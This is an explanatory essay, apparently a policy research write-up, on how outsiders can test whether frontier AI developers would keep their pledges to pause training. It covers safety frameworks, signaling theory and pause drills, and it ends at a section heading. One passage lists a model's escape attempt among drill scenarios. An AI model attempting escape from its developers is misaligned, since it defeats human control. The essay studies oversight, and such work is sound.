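# Early Tests of AI Developers' Willingness to Pause

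## What is being tested, and why not wait for the trigger?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Several of these companies have promised to stop training a model, or keep it from the public, if it becomes too dangerous for its safeguards. They would lose money and perhaps their lead over rivals by stopping, and the law puts little pressure on them to stop. Outsiders therefore have good reason to find out ahead of time whether the companies would keep the promise.

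Developers make their pause commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write them, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Anthropic was among the eight but has since removed its pause commitment.

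The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a certain capability, then the developer responds in a certain way. A trigger is an "if" condition, usually a capability threshold, at which a framework calls for a pause or for withholding a model. A pause stops some or all training of a model or class of models until stated conditions are met. Withholding means keeping a finished model from release, or limiting who may use it, for safety reasons. Withholding a model gives up income from it. A pause can cost more because it also delays the models that would have built on the interrupted work.

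### OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold

The best trigger to learn from is the Critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), because a company has reached it. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that it thinks could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two levels, High, which requires adequate safeguards before a model is released, and Critical, which requires them while the model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI ever means to release it.

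In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human intervention, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems." (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed.) The second is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

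OpenAI's prescribed response is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for the Critical level. Because OpenAI writes these standards itself, the length of the pause depends partly on how fast it can settle on ones it finds adequate. It must also judge that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the panel. The board may reverse the decision.

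On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold and judged the safeguards it had built in the meantime sufficient for release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features at first. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer.

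### Willing, able, or neither

Willingness means that a developer would pause even if doing so hurt its interests and nobody forced it to. Ability means having the authority, procedures, technology and money to carry out a pause. Stated intention is what the company has announced it will do, which it can announce without being willing or able to pause.

Four companies with the same halt clause in their frameworks could differ in their willingness and ability to pause. The first is willing and able. When its tests cross the threshold, the chief executive gives the order, the engineers know which runs to stop, and the company has enough cash to last through the delay. The second is willing but unable. Its chief executive gives the same order, but some training continues because nobody has a full list of the runs, or training resumes too soon because the money runs out after six weeks. The third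 is able but unwilling. It has the list, the technical means to stop the runs and the money, but finds a reason not to use them. The fourth is neither willing nor able, so it doesn't try to pause and would fail if it did.

Until the trigger comes, all four can publish the same statement, so stated intentions don't distinguish them. The ability to pause is easier to observe. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If accurate, that figure is good evidence that OpenAI has the technology for a pause, but it doesn't show whether anyone would decide to use it. A company that never intends to pause a major training run might build the same system, because it would still need to stop malfunctioning programs.

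A developer that is able and willing to pause looks like one that is able but unwilling, and telling them apart is the hard part of the exercise. The unwilling one may even look like the best-prepared firm in the industry. The two kinds of developer that are unable to pause also look alike, and it may be impossible to tell them apart even after the trigger, because both would keep training and seem from outside to have broken their word. The difference still matters for what to do next, because money, practice and better tools would help the developer that wanted to stop but would only make the other one able and still unwilling.

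Willingness also comes in degrees. A company that would pause for two weeks might refuse to pause for six months. Willingness depends on particular people too. OpenAI's framework gives the decision to the chief executive, so a finding about OpenAI's willingness is in large part a finding about its current chief executive and board, and one resignation could make it out of date.

### Why the trigger is a poor test

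What a company does at the trigger, with real money at stake, is better evidence of its willingness to pause than anything it does in rehearsal. This is the argument for waiting, and an observer who could watch many triggers would hardly need other tests.

But triggers are rare. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 and designated its first Critical model in September 2026, so nearly three years at one of the world's busiest developers produced one observation, with one particular amount at stake. Lesser warnings are more common. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

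The developer also usually judges for itself whether the event has happened. OpenAI bases the finding on test results and on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and a condition that depends on "many" hardened systems leaves room for argument. Outside evaluators test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it, and only "when available and feasible." An unwilling developer therefore never has to break its promise, because it can find that the model falls just short. An outsider who sees training continue cannot tell whether the model is safe enough or the developer chose a convenient verdict.

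The looseness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps such as pausing, and often left it unclear who had the final say. These scores measure documents rather than conduct, so a company with a vague document might still behave well, but outsiders have fewer clear commitments to hold it to.

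A developer can also change the rule before it applies. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. The two cybersecurity conditions it applied to Astra in 2026 matched the 2025 ones almost word for word, but that consistency can't be relied on. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly disclose 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Zhu used a language model for the first pass of coding and had no second human coder, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but 75% is far from an even split.

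The law does not close this gap. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company can avoid a violation by weakening the framework first. It must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days, as Zhu explains, but the justification need not list each change.

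OpenAI can even lower its requirements without rewriting its framework. The framework allows this if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI would mostly be enforcing them on itself, at a time when it was worried about falling behind.

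The last problem is timing. Older industries learned safety largely from accidents. When a plane crashed, investigators worked out why and regulators changed the rules. Stelling and colleagues point out that this method fails where the first accident could be irreversible or global in scale. Waiting for the trigger to find out whether a developer will stop has a similar problem. If the developer refuses, the dangerous model already exists and the company is still training it, while a legislature would need months to respond.

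### Testing earlier

Four main methods can provide evidence sooner. A pause drill rehearses a halt, on paper or on a live system, when no danger requires one. A halting plan states in writing who would stop which work, how, for how long, and what would allow a restart. A conditional forecast is a probability, recorded in advance, that a developer will act in a certain way if a stated condition occurs. Lower-tier activation means switching on the safeguards that a framework requires at a risk level below the one that requires a pause, so that observers can see how the company handles a smaller sacrifice.

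Now that OpenAI has reached one trigger, testing "before the trigger" means testing before the next one, and a pause at the next trigger will probably give up more progress. One way for a model to meet the same framework's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is to speed up research so that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of about twenty), and to keep up that pace for several months. In that example, a two-week pause would give up half a generation of progress, compared with a tenth at the 2024 pace.

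That trigger may not keep its present form. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. By late September, it was working on a further framework for its training practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wrote there that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run, a late stage of training in which a model improves by trial, error and reward. A test of willingness held today might therefore concern a promise whose wording will have changed by the time the trigger is met.

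Regulators would be the most obvious users of the results. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary for that purpose. An official with good evidence that a company wouldn't keep its promise could press for inspections or a binding rule while there was still time. The worst error for that official would be to trust a developer that passed the test but was unwilling to pause.

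An insurer could tolerate more uncertainty, since it needs only a rough probability to set a price. Stelling and colleagues say investors could use assessments of frameworks to gauge their exposure to AI risks, though an investor might well see strong evidence of willingness to pause as bad for next year's revenue. Employees have a more personal stake, since they choose where to work and when to raise an alarm, and some of them would have to carry out the halt.

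Rivals may need the evidence most. Some developers make competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to pause only if rivals are behind or take comparable precautions. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, OpenAI called for frontier developers to pace their work through collective action, with governments helping to monitor and coordinate it. A company that will stop only if the others stop has to judge, before any of them has stopped, what the others would do.

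## What makes a test informative about willingness?

A pass is evidence of willingness only if an unwilling developer would have been less likely to pass than a willing one. The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of that result from a willing developer divided by its probability from an unwilling one. If 90% of willing developers and 70% of unwilling ones would pass a test, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 90 divided by 70, or about 1.3. A result with a ratio of 1 carries no information about willingness, and a result with a ratio below 1 is evidence of unwillingness.

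Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much the observer's estimate should change. The observer writes the starting probability (the prior) as odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. Someone who thinks a developer is 40% likely to be willing to pause has odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 1.3 gives odds of about 0.87, which is a probability of about 46%.

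### A cheap test and a costly one

Suppose that 40 of 100 developers are willing to pause, and an observer asks each of the 100 for a written description of how it would do so. Developers give up almost nothing by complying, so 36 of the willing ones (90%) and 42 of the unwilling ones (70%) provide a description. Willing developers then make up 36 of the 78 that pass the test (46%) and 4 of the 22 that fail (18%).

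Now the observer asks each developer to stop its largest training run for several weeks. Only 24 of the willing developers (60%) agree, because the rest think the exercise isn't worth the interruption. But just 6 of the unwilling ones (10%) agree. A developer that passes this test has an 80% chance of being willing, and one that fails has about a 23% chance.

| Test and result | Developers with this result, out of 100 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of willingness, up or down from 40% |
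|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test, pass | 78 | 1.3 | 46% |
| Cheap test, fail | 22 | 0.33 | 18% |
| Costly test, pass | 30 | 6 | 80% |
| Costly test, fail | 70 | 0.44 | 23% |

Easy tests are therefore informative mainly when a developer fails them. A pass raises the observer's estimate of the developer's willingness by six percentage points and a failure lowers it by 22, but failures are uncommon, so the observer usually learns very little. An easy test can still be worth holding because it takes so little effort and occasionally exposes a company that refuses even a small request. Failing a demanding test is slightly weaker evidence against a developer than failing an easy one, because many willing developers also refuse demanding requests.

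Nobody has measured these pass rates for AI developers, so the percentages here are only illustrations. The likelihood ratio is still useful because it separates disagreement about a developer from disagreement about how informative a test is, which people tend to confuse. A skeptic who starts at 10% and an optimist who starts at 80% can agree on the likelihood ratio of the costly test and still disagree about a developer that passes it, with the skeptic moving to 40% and the optimist to 96%.

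The least reliable number is the pass rate among unwilling developers. If 30% of them would pass the costly test instead of 10%, the ratio falls from 6 to 2, and a pass raises the observer's estimate that the developer is willing to only 57%. Unwilling developers have a strong incentive to find ways to pass. Before multiplying the ratios of several tests, an observer also has to check that an unwilling developer couldn't pass them all with the same trick.

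### Why promises carry little information

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that a sender gives up nothing by sending. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, where neither party could do better by changing only its own behavior, the sender in effect names a range instead of an exact figure. The message can be more informative when the two parties want more similar things.

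Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare cover some special cases. If sender and receiver want the same thing, complete honesty can be an equilibrium. If their interests are directly opposed, talking leaves both no better off than meaningless babble would. A sender who wants the same response whatever the truth is must be indifferent among all the messages it ever sends, because if one of them earned a better response, it would always send that one.

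AI developers are close to this last case. Whether or not a developer is willing to pause, it would like regulators to trust it and customers to feel safe. A promise to pause is received better than a refusal to promise, so willing and unwilling developers both have a reason to publish one, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A missing or vague promise is more informative, because the company has failed a test that is easy to pass. The assessment by Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they would pause development until their controls were good enough. Eight scored 25% or less, and none scored above 50%. Meta clearly committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat, which excludes a model no more dangerous than what is already available. Elon Musk's xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system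 if the risks were "material and unjustifiable."

Some of this hedging may come from lawyers. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, so even a company that intends to pause has a reason to promise less than it means to do. This makes willing developers more likely to fail a test that looks for a firm promise, so a vague promise is weaker evidence of unwillingness than it seems.

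### Why cost can separate the willing from the unwilling

Employers have a similar problem because all job applicants claim to be good workers. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how a credential could separate the good workers from the rest even if education taught them nothing useful. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so enough education raises a worker's pay by 1.

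Suppose the employer requires 1.5 units of education. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so doesn't get the education. A more productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so gets it. This makes the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive true. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1 everyone gets the education, and above 2 nobody does.

The example applies fairly directly to pauses. Suppose that passing a test earns any developer goodwill worth $100 million, and that the test delays training at a cost of $150 million. An unwilling developer would lose $50 million, so it declines. A willing developer had already planned to spend $75 million of that on safety work, which it can do during the delay. The test costs it only the other $75 million, so it accepts. Now suppose a government exempts companies from inspections if they pass, which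 doubles the reward to $200 million. With a reward this large, both developers take the test, and passing no longer shows which one is willing.

Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs more for people who lack the quality in question. This is harder to satisfy with AI developers than with students, because stopping a run of a given size costs about the same at a willing company as at an unwilling one. The difference has to come from the value the willing company places on the halt, and differences in wealth can easily outweigh it. A rich, unwilling developer may absorb a delay that a poorer, willing one can't afford.

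Spence also pointed out that a characteristic may be a good signal for some jobs and useless for others. Similarly, a drill that is easy for any company with well-organized engineers would be a fair test of a company's ability to pause but a poor test of its willingness.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to make a threat believable. It can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, such as by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

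A developer that delays a release sinks a cost, because it can't recover the lost sales whatever it does at the next trigger. It can instead tie its hands by publishing a promise to pause, provided that someone would penalize it for breaking the promise. This seems the better option for a sincere company, which expects to keep its word and avoid the penalty. But the company may be able to release itself from the promise.

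Anthropic's first framework contained a commitment to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Zhu found that version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk." A narrower commitment to pause some training remained for a time, but Anthropic later replaced it with a promise to delay as needed as long as it believed it had a significant lead. Whatever the reasons for these changes, Anthropic could rewrite the original pledge, so the pledge was only as binding as the penalty for rewriting it.

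Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, which is a puzzle for the model. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) offered a possible explanation. Mobilizing troops costs money but also improves the chances of winning a war, and bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Similarly, spending on AI safeguards costs a company money but also lets it sell more capable models. A developer unwilling to pause might spend heavily on safeguards just to sell those models.

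*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. The sender pays installment costs later, whether or not it keeps its word, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base. It bears reducible costs up front but can offset them by following through. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo, which was a burden at the time but would have made a war less costly to fight. A developer could similarly renegotiate its customer contracts to allow for long delays. It would pay for the concession now, but a later pause would cost it less.

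Quek then tested how 1,707 American adults, recruited online, reacted to each kind of cost. They read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and attached no cost, a low cost or a high cost to the threat. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
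| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the low level, only reducible costs made the threat more believable than no cost at all, perhaps because people expect a sender to try to recover what it spent. The other three kinds made the threat slightly less believable, though the drop was small enough to be chance. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. The participants were judging an imaginary war, so the scores shouldn't be applied precisely to AI companies.

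The experiment also measured what observers believed, not whether those beliefs were accurate. In Quek's earlier games, players assigned strong resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal did contain information. But the players who could receive it were just as likely to give way without it.

### How *Decoding Intentions* applied the theory to AI companies

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied these four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper's examples included public commitments to test and evaluate models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), tools for keeping account of the chips in data centers (installment costs), and research into more interpretable models (reducible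 costs). Most of these would show that a company or government takes safety seriously in general, but a company could do all of them without being willing to stop a training run.

The CSET paper's case study of language models came closer. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked it, but according to the CSET paper, it largely failed as a signal of commitment to safety because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. That release had set off a scramble among competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview and had not meant it as a message about safety.

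Anthropic, the contrasting example, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, and the authors classed the income it gave up as an installment cost. Judged by likelihood ratios, the delay was the stronger of the two signals, because an unwilling company would find it easier to publish a document than to forgo sales. It is hard to judge how much stronger, because a young company that wasn't ready to serve millions of users would have given up less by waiting and might have waited anyway.

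The same argument came up again in 2026, with more money involved. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that on April 7 Anthropic released a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. Selected partners got access so that they could strengthen their defenses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing," according to Index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear-based*.

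Altman runs a competitor and is not a neutral judge, but his objection is the right one. If withholding a model brings in enough prestige and paying partners, a developer unwilling to pause would do it too. Settling the matter would require estimating what Anthropic lost in general sales and what it gained from the limited release.

### The stakes gap

Any test that a company will agree to before a trigger is likely to require a much smaller sacrifice than a pause at the trigger itself. The test might delay a training run by days, while the company might lose its place in the market during a real pause. Probably the most important uncertainty is whether a company's behavior in the test predicts what it would do at the trigger.

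Suppose that out of 100 developers, 40 would pause for either two weeks or six months if they had to, another 40 would pause for two weeks but no longer, and the remaining 20 would do neither. Seeing a developer pause for two weeks would then raise the probability that it would pause for six months from 40% to only 50%. If the middle group had five developers instead of 40, and the first group still had 40, the probability would rise to 89%. The argument over the stakes gap is largely about how many developers are in the middle group, which nobody knows.

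There are decent reasons to think small pauses predict large ones. The same chief executive and board may be in charge both times. A company that has paused once knows how to do it, and its employees can point to the precedent if management hesitates next time. A public pause also puts a little pressure on the company to pause again, since refusing would look worse once it had agreed before.

A real trigger would also involve greater danger, and so a stronger reason to stop. A developer might refuse to halt a valuable run for a drill it considers pointless, but halt the same run for a genuine threat. Failing the drill would then make the developer look less willing to pause than it is.

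A short pause and a long one may not be the same kind of decision. A research director might be able to approve a delay of three days. A delay of six months would involve the board, the investors and the biggest customers, whose willingness a short pause doesn't test. A company also gives up work one day at a time during a long pause. On the day it announces that it will stop for as long as necessary, it has given up only one day of work, and it can change its mind on any day after that.

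Developers' interest in their reputations can also make tests less informative. Spence's model was about people who enter the job market too rarely for a reputation for honesty to be worth building. Frontier developers are few, and they deal with the same regulators year after year. An unwilling developer could therefore have good reason to pass several small tests, so that regulators trust it when it matters.

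Anthropic's record doesn't clearly support either side. *Decoding Intentions* praised the company for holding back Claude. Anthropic later dropped its unilateral promise to pause, but it still paused some training in the summer of 2026.

On balance, refusing a short pause is better evidence of how a company would respond to a long one than agreeing is. A company that won't give up three days for a reason it accepts as serious is unlikely to give up six months, whereas agreeing to three days rules out only the most extreme unwillingness. Observers could learn more from a series of tests that demand increasing sacrifices, because each one would shrink the group of companies that have agreed so far but would refuse a long pause.

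### Questions to put to any test

How informative a test is depends on what it requires developers to give up and which developers would lose more. Money alone is a poor measure of that loss. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. A developer with plenty of cash and a narrow lead might give up $100 million more readily than two weeks. The loss also has to last. If engineers stop one run and move its chips to another that was waiting for them, the company has lost very little.

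A surprise test can be more informative than an announced one. Advance notice gives an unwilling developer time to prepare a good performance. Surprise removes that chance, but it also makes some willing developers with poor procedures fail. Suppose that, on a test that demands little, 90% of willing developers and 70% of unwilling ones pass with notice, but only 75% and 30% pass without notice. The likelihood ratio of a pass then rises from 1.3 to 2.5, even though more willing developers fail.

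The best evidence may come from conduct that a company never thought of as a test. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls what organizations reveal in the course of ordinary business "natural" signals. ChatGPT's release was one such signal. The paper suggests that judging trustworthiness without relying on explicit promises may be more useful than trying to make those promises credible. But companies learn what outsiders are watching, and one problem the paper expects is that bad incentives will change what a signal means.

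How informative a test is depends partly on who observes it. If the only account of a halt comes from the company that held it, outsiders are again relying on statements the company could make whether or not it was willing to pause. Outside observers can also misjudge the evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how governments judge their adversaries' intentions, found that political leaders sometimes ignored costly signals and paid more attention to vivid, personal impressions, while intelligence agencies tended to concentrate on the adversary's stock of weapons. By analogy, a minister might put too much weight on a frank conversation with a chief executive, and an auditor might count shutdown switches because they are easy to count, even though they are evidence of ability rather than willingness.

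A test is more informative if the developer can't undo what it did. A company can quickly reverse a policy, but it can't get back the sales it lost during a delay. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use advanced AI to overpower them, contrasts costly signals with "foreclosure guarantees," which make it difficult or impossible to break the promise afterward. A developer could provide such a guarantee by letting an outside body decide whether a training run continues. Its conduct when the pause was triggered would then be no evidence of its willingness, because it would have no choice left to make. But voluntarily handing over control would be very strong evidence.

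A test is more informative the more closely it resembles the real decision. A close match would involve the people who would really decide, a run the company badly wants to finish, competitors who keep working in the meantime, and doubt about whether the trigger has been reached. A drill that opens by announcing that a model has crossed the threshold leaves out that doubt, which would be an unwilling developer's easiest excuse not to pause.

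## What can a pause drill show?

A pause drill can range from an afternoon's conversation to the shutdown of a working training run. Cheap drills are a good way to find out whether a company knows how to pause. Its willingness to pause is harder to test, because everyone in a drill normally knows that the danger is imaginary and that work will soon start again.

### Three grades of drill

The simplest grade is a discussion exercise, which emergency planners call a tabletop. The chief executive, the head of research, a security manager and a lawyer spend two or three hours working through a scenario read out by an organizer, such as a model in training doing unexpectedly well on hacking tests. They discuss who needs to know, who can stop the run, and what happens if the chief executive is on a plane. Observers record how long the group takes to decide, whether two people both believe the decision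 is theirs, and which questions nobody can answer. The exercise uses no computing time and is a good way to find gaps in a plan. But an executive gives up nothing by promising in a meeting to stop the run, so this grade has the same weakness as a published commitment.

A rehearsal of the decision chain is more demanding. The organizers write a set of simulated evaluation results and send it through the company's normal channels to the people who would receive real ones. At OpenAI, it would go to the Safety Advisory Group and then to the chief executive, whose decision the board could reverse. Observers time each step and note who tries to overrule whom. The organizers can also run the rehearsal twice, putting the model right at the threshold both times but adding in the second that a rival plans to release a similar model in two weeks. If the executives halt training the first time and continue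 the second, the difference is some evidence of how competition affects their decisions. The two rehearsals would have to be months apart, or the executives would guess the purpose of the comparison.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contains a scenario that could serve as a script for a drill. Staff discover a more effective way to prompt a model and project that hacking ability will reach the Critical level within six months, once a new model finishes training. They request an urgent review. The Safety Advisory Group and then the chief executive agree with them, the board lets the decision stand, and training of the new model stops until safeguards are in place.

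This scenario would be too easy as a drill because nobody objects. A better script would include a head of research who thinks the projection is wrong. In some drills, the right answer would be to continue. If every drill ends in a halt, executives will learn to order one without reading the evidence.

Who has the power to stop the run matters as much as how fast they use it. The online commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposed giving every group in OpenAI's decision chain a button to halt work in an emergency until people had time to think. It cited the space shuttle *Challenger*, which managers launched in 1986 against the advice of engineers, who had no veto. OpenAI's safety advisers have no veto either. A drill can show what happens when they recommend a halt and the chief executive is reluctant.

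The most demanding grade of drill is a live halt, in which the company stops a real run and then restarts it. Observers record the time between the order and the moment the last chip stops, whether engineers found every copy of the model in training, whether training resumes intact, and how much computing time the company lost. Meta counted 466 interruptions, most of them unplanned, in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Because interruptions are common, engineers save the state of a run often. A competent company should therefore pass the purely technical part, and observers learn more from whether anyone asks for an exemption.

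### A live drill, step by step

Suppose a company agrees to let an outside evaluator call one halt of about a day in the next six months, on a date only the evaluator knows. The halt would apply to an RL run that uses 20,000 chips for 60 days. At $3 per chip per hour, the run costs $60,000 an hour, or about $86 million in total. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | What observers record |
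|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The evaluator gives the company's testing team simulated results, marked as an exercise, that put the model close to the trigger. | The clock starts. |
| 9:45 | The testing team requests an urgent review. | 45 minutes to raise the alarm |
| 11:00 | The safety advisers recommend a halt. The head of research objects that two of the tests are flawed. | Who objected, and why |
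| 12:10 | The chief executive overrules the objection and orders the halt. | Time to decide: 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 12:30 | Engineers save the state of the run and stop it. | Apparent time to stop: 20 minutes |
| 13:25 | A search finds two smaller runs still training copies of the model. Engineers stop them too. | Actual time to stop: 75 minutes |
| Wednesday, 12:30 | The evaluator allows a restart, and engineers reload the saved state. | Whether the chips stayed idle for the full 24 hours |
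| 16:30 | The main run is back at full speed, and its results match those from before the halt. | Time to restart: 4 hours; training intact |

The main run loses 28 hours, which is 560,000 chip-hours or about $1.7 million. The most valuable finding is probably the one at 13:25, because without that search the company could have sincerely reported that it stopped within 20 minutes, even though the same model was still training elsewhere.

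The drill is a weak test of willingness to pause. It takes up about 2% of the run's budget, and an unwilling developer could easily spare that much to get a good report. A six-month pause would leave the same chips idle for roughly 156 times as long.

The drill also makes restarting look easier than it would be after a real pause, because nothing about the run changes during the drill. After the security incident that preceded its summer pause, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On August 18, a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems. A drill could include some of this work by requiring the company to install a new safeguard before it restarts.

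### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

OpenAI once planned to hold regular drills. In its 2023 framework, it put its Preparedness team, which evaluates dangerous capabilities, in charge of "safety drills." The Safety Advisory Group was to call for them at least once a year, though this minimum was only a recommendation. The drills would let staff practice default responses to foreseeable emergencies and build "muscle memory." OpenAI also wanted to work out how to stress-test those responses against business and cultural pressures. Such a stress test would come close to testing willingness to pause, since commercial pressure is the main reason to expect a company to keep training.

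The plan lasted sixteen months, until OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes in the April 2025 version. It said it was turning to a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work. Red-teaming is useful, but it tests whether a safeguard stops an attacker, and it doesn't require any executive to give up a training run. OpenAI kept its fast-track procedure for risks that develop suddenly but no longer set a schedule for rehearsing it.

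Anthropic's promise was more specific about pauses but less so about timing. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's safety framework, Anthropic promised in May 2025 to develop procedures for several kinds of incident. The first listed was "pausing training in response to reaching Capability Thresholds." The others were a security incident involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and severe failures of the safeguards on released models. The company also said, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios," but it set no frequency and did not promise to publish the results. It also planned to warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen, which is sensible because a halt is harder to carry out if it comes as a surprise.

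Version 2 of the policy took effect in October 2024 and lasted, with small revisions, until a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists eight governance measures, and none of them is an exercise. The promise to run exercises was probably removed in the February rewrite, because the later revisions were narrow. Anthropic keeps many of its concrete goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, so the change doesn't prove that it stopped running exercises. But one of the eight measures is a roughly annual third-party review of whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. If the promise were still in the policy, the reviewer could ask for proof that the exercises took place.

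The rewrite also changed what Anthropic would need to rehearse. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment to pause depended on whether the company's own safeguards were ready. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that the competitors who are close have good safeguards. A realistic drill would now have to include simulated information about competitors. That would make the drill harder to design but more interesting, because executives could disagree about the competition as well as the model.

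There is no public evidence that either company ever held a pause drill, but they may have held some privately, since neither had promised to publish an account. Both paused some training in the summer of 2026 without any publicly known drill, so a company can evidently stop some of its work without one.

A participant in one online discussion proposed that Anthropic write explicit plans for several scenarios and hold drills for them where it made sense. The scenarios included a pause required by the RSP, a model's attempt to escape, the theft of model weights, and a competitor's credible claim to have AI that would give it a decisive advantage. The participant wanted Anthropic to publish the plans, or at least get outside feedback on them.

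### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

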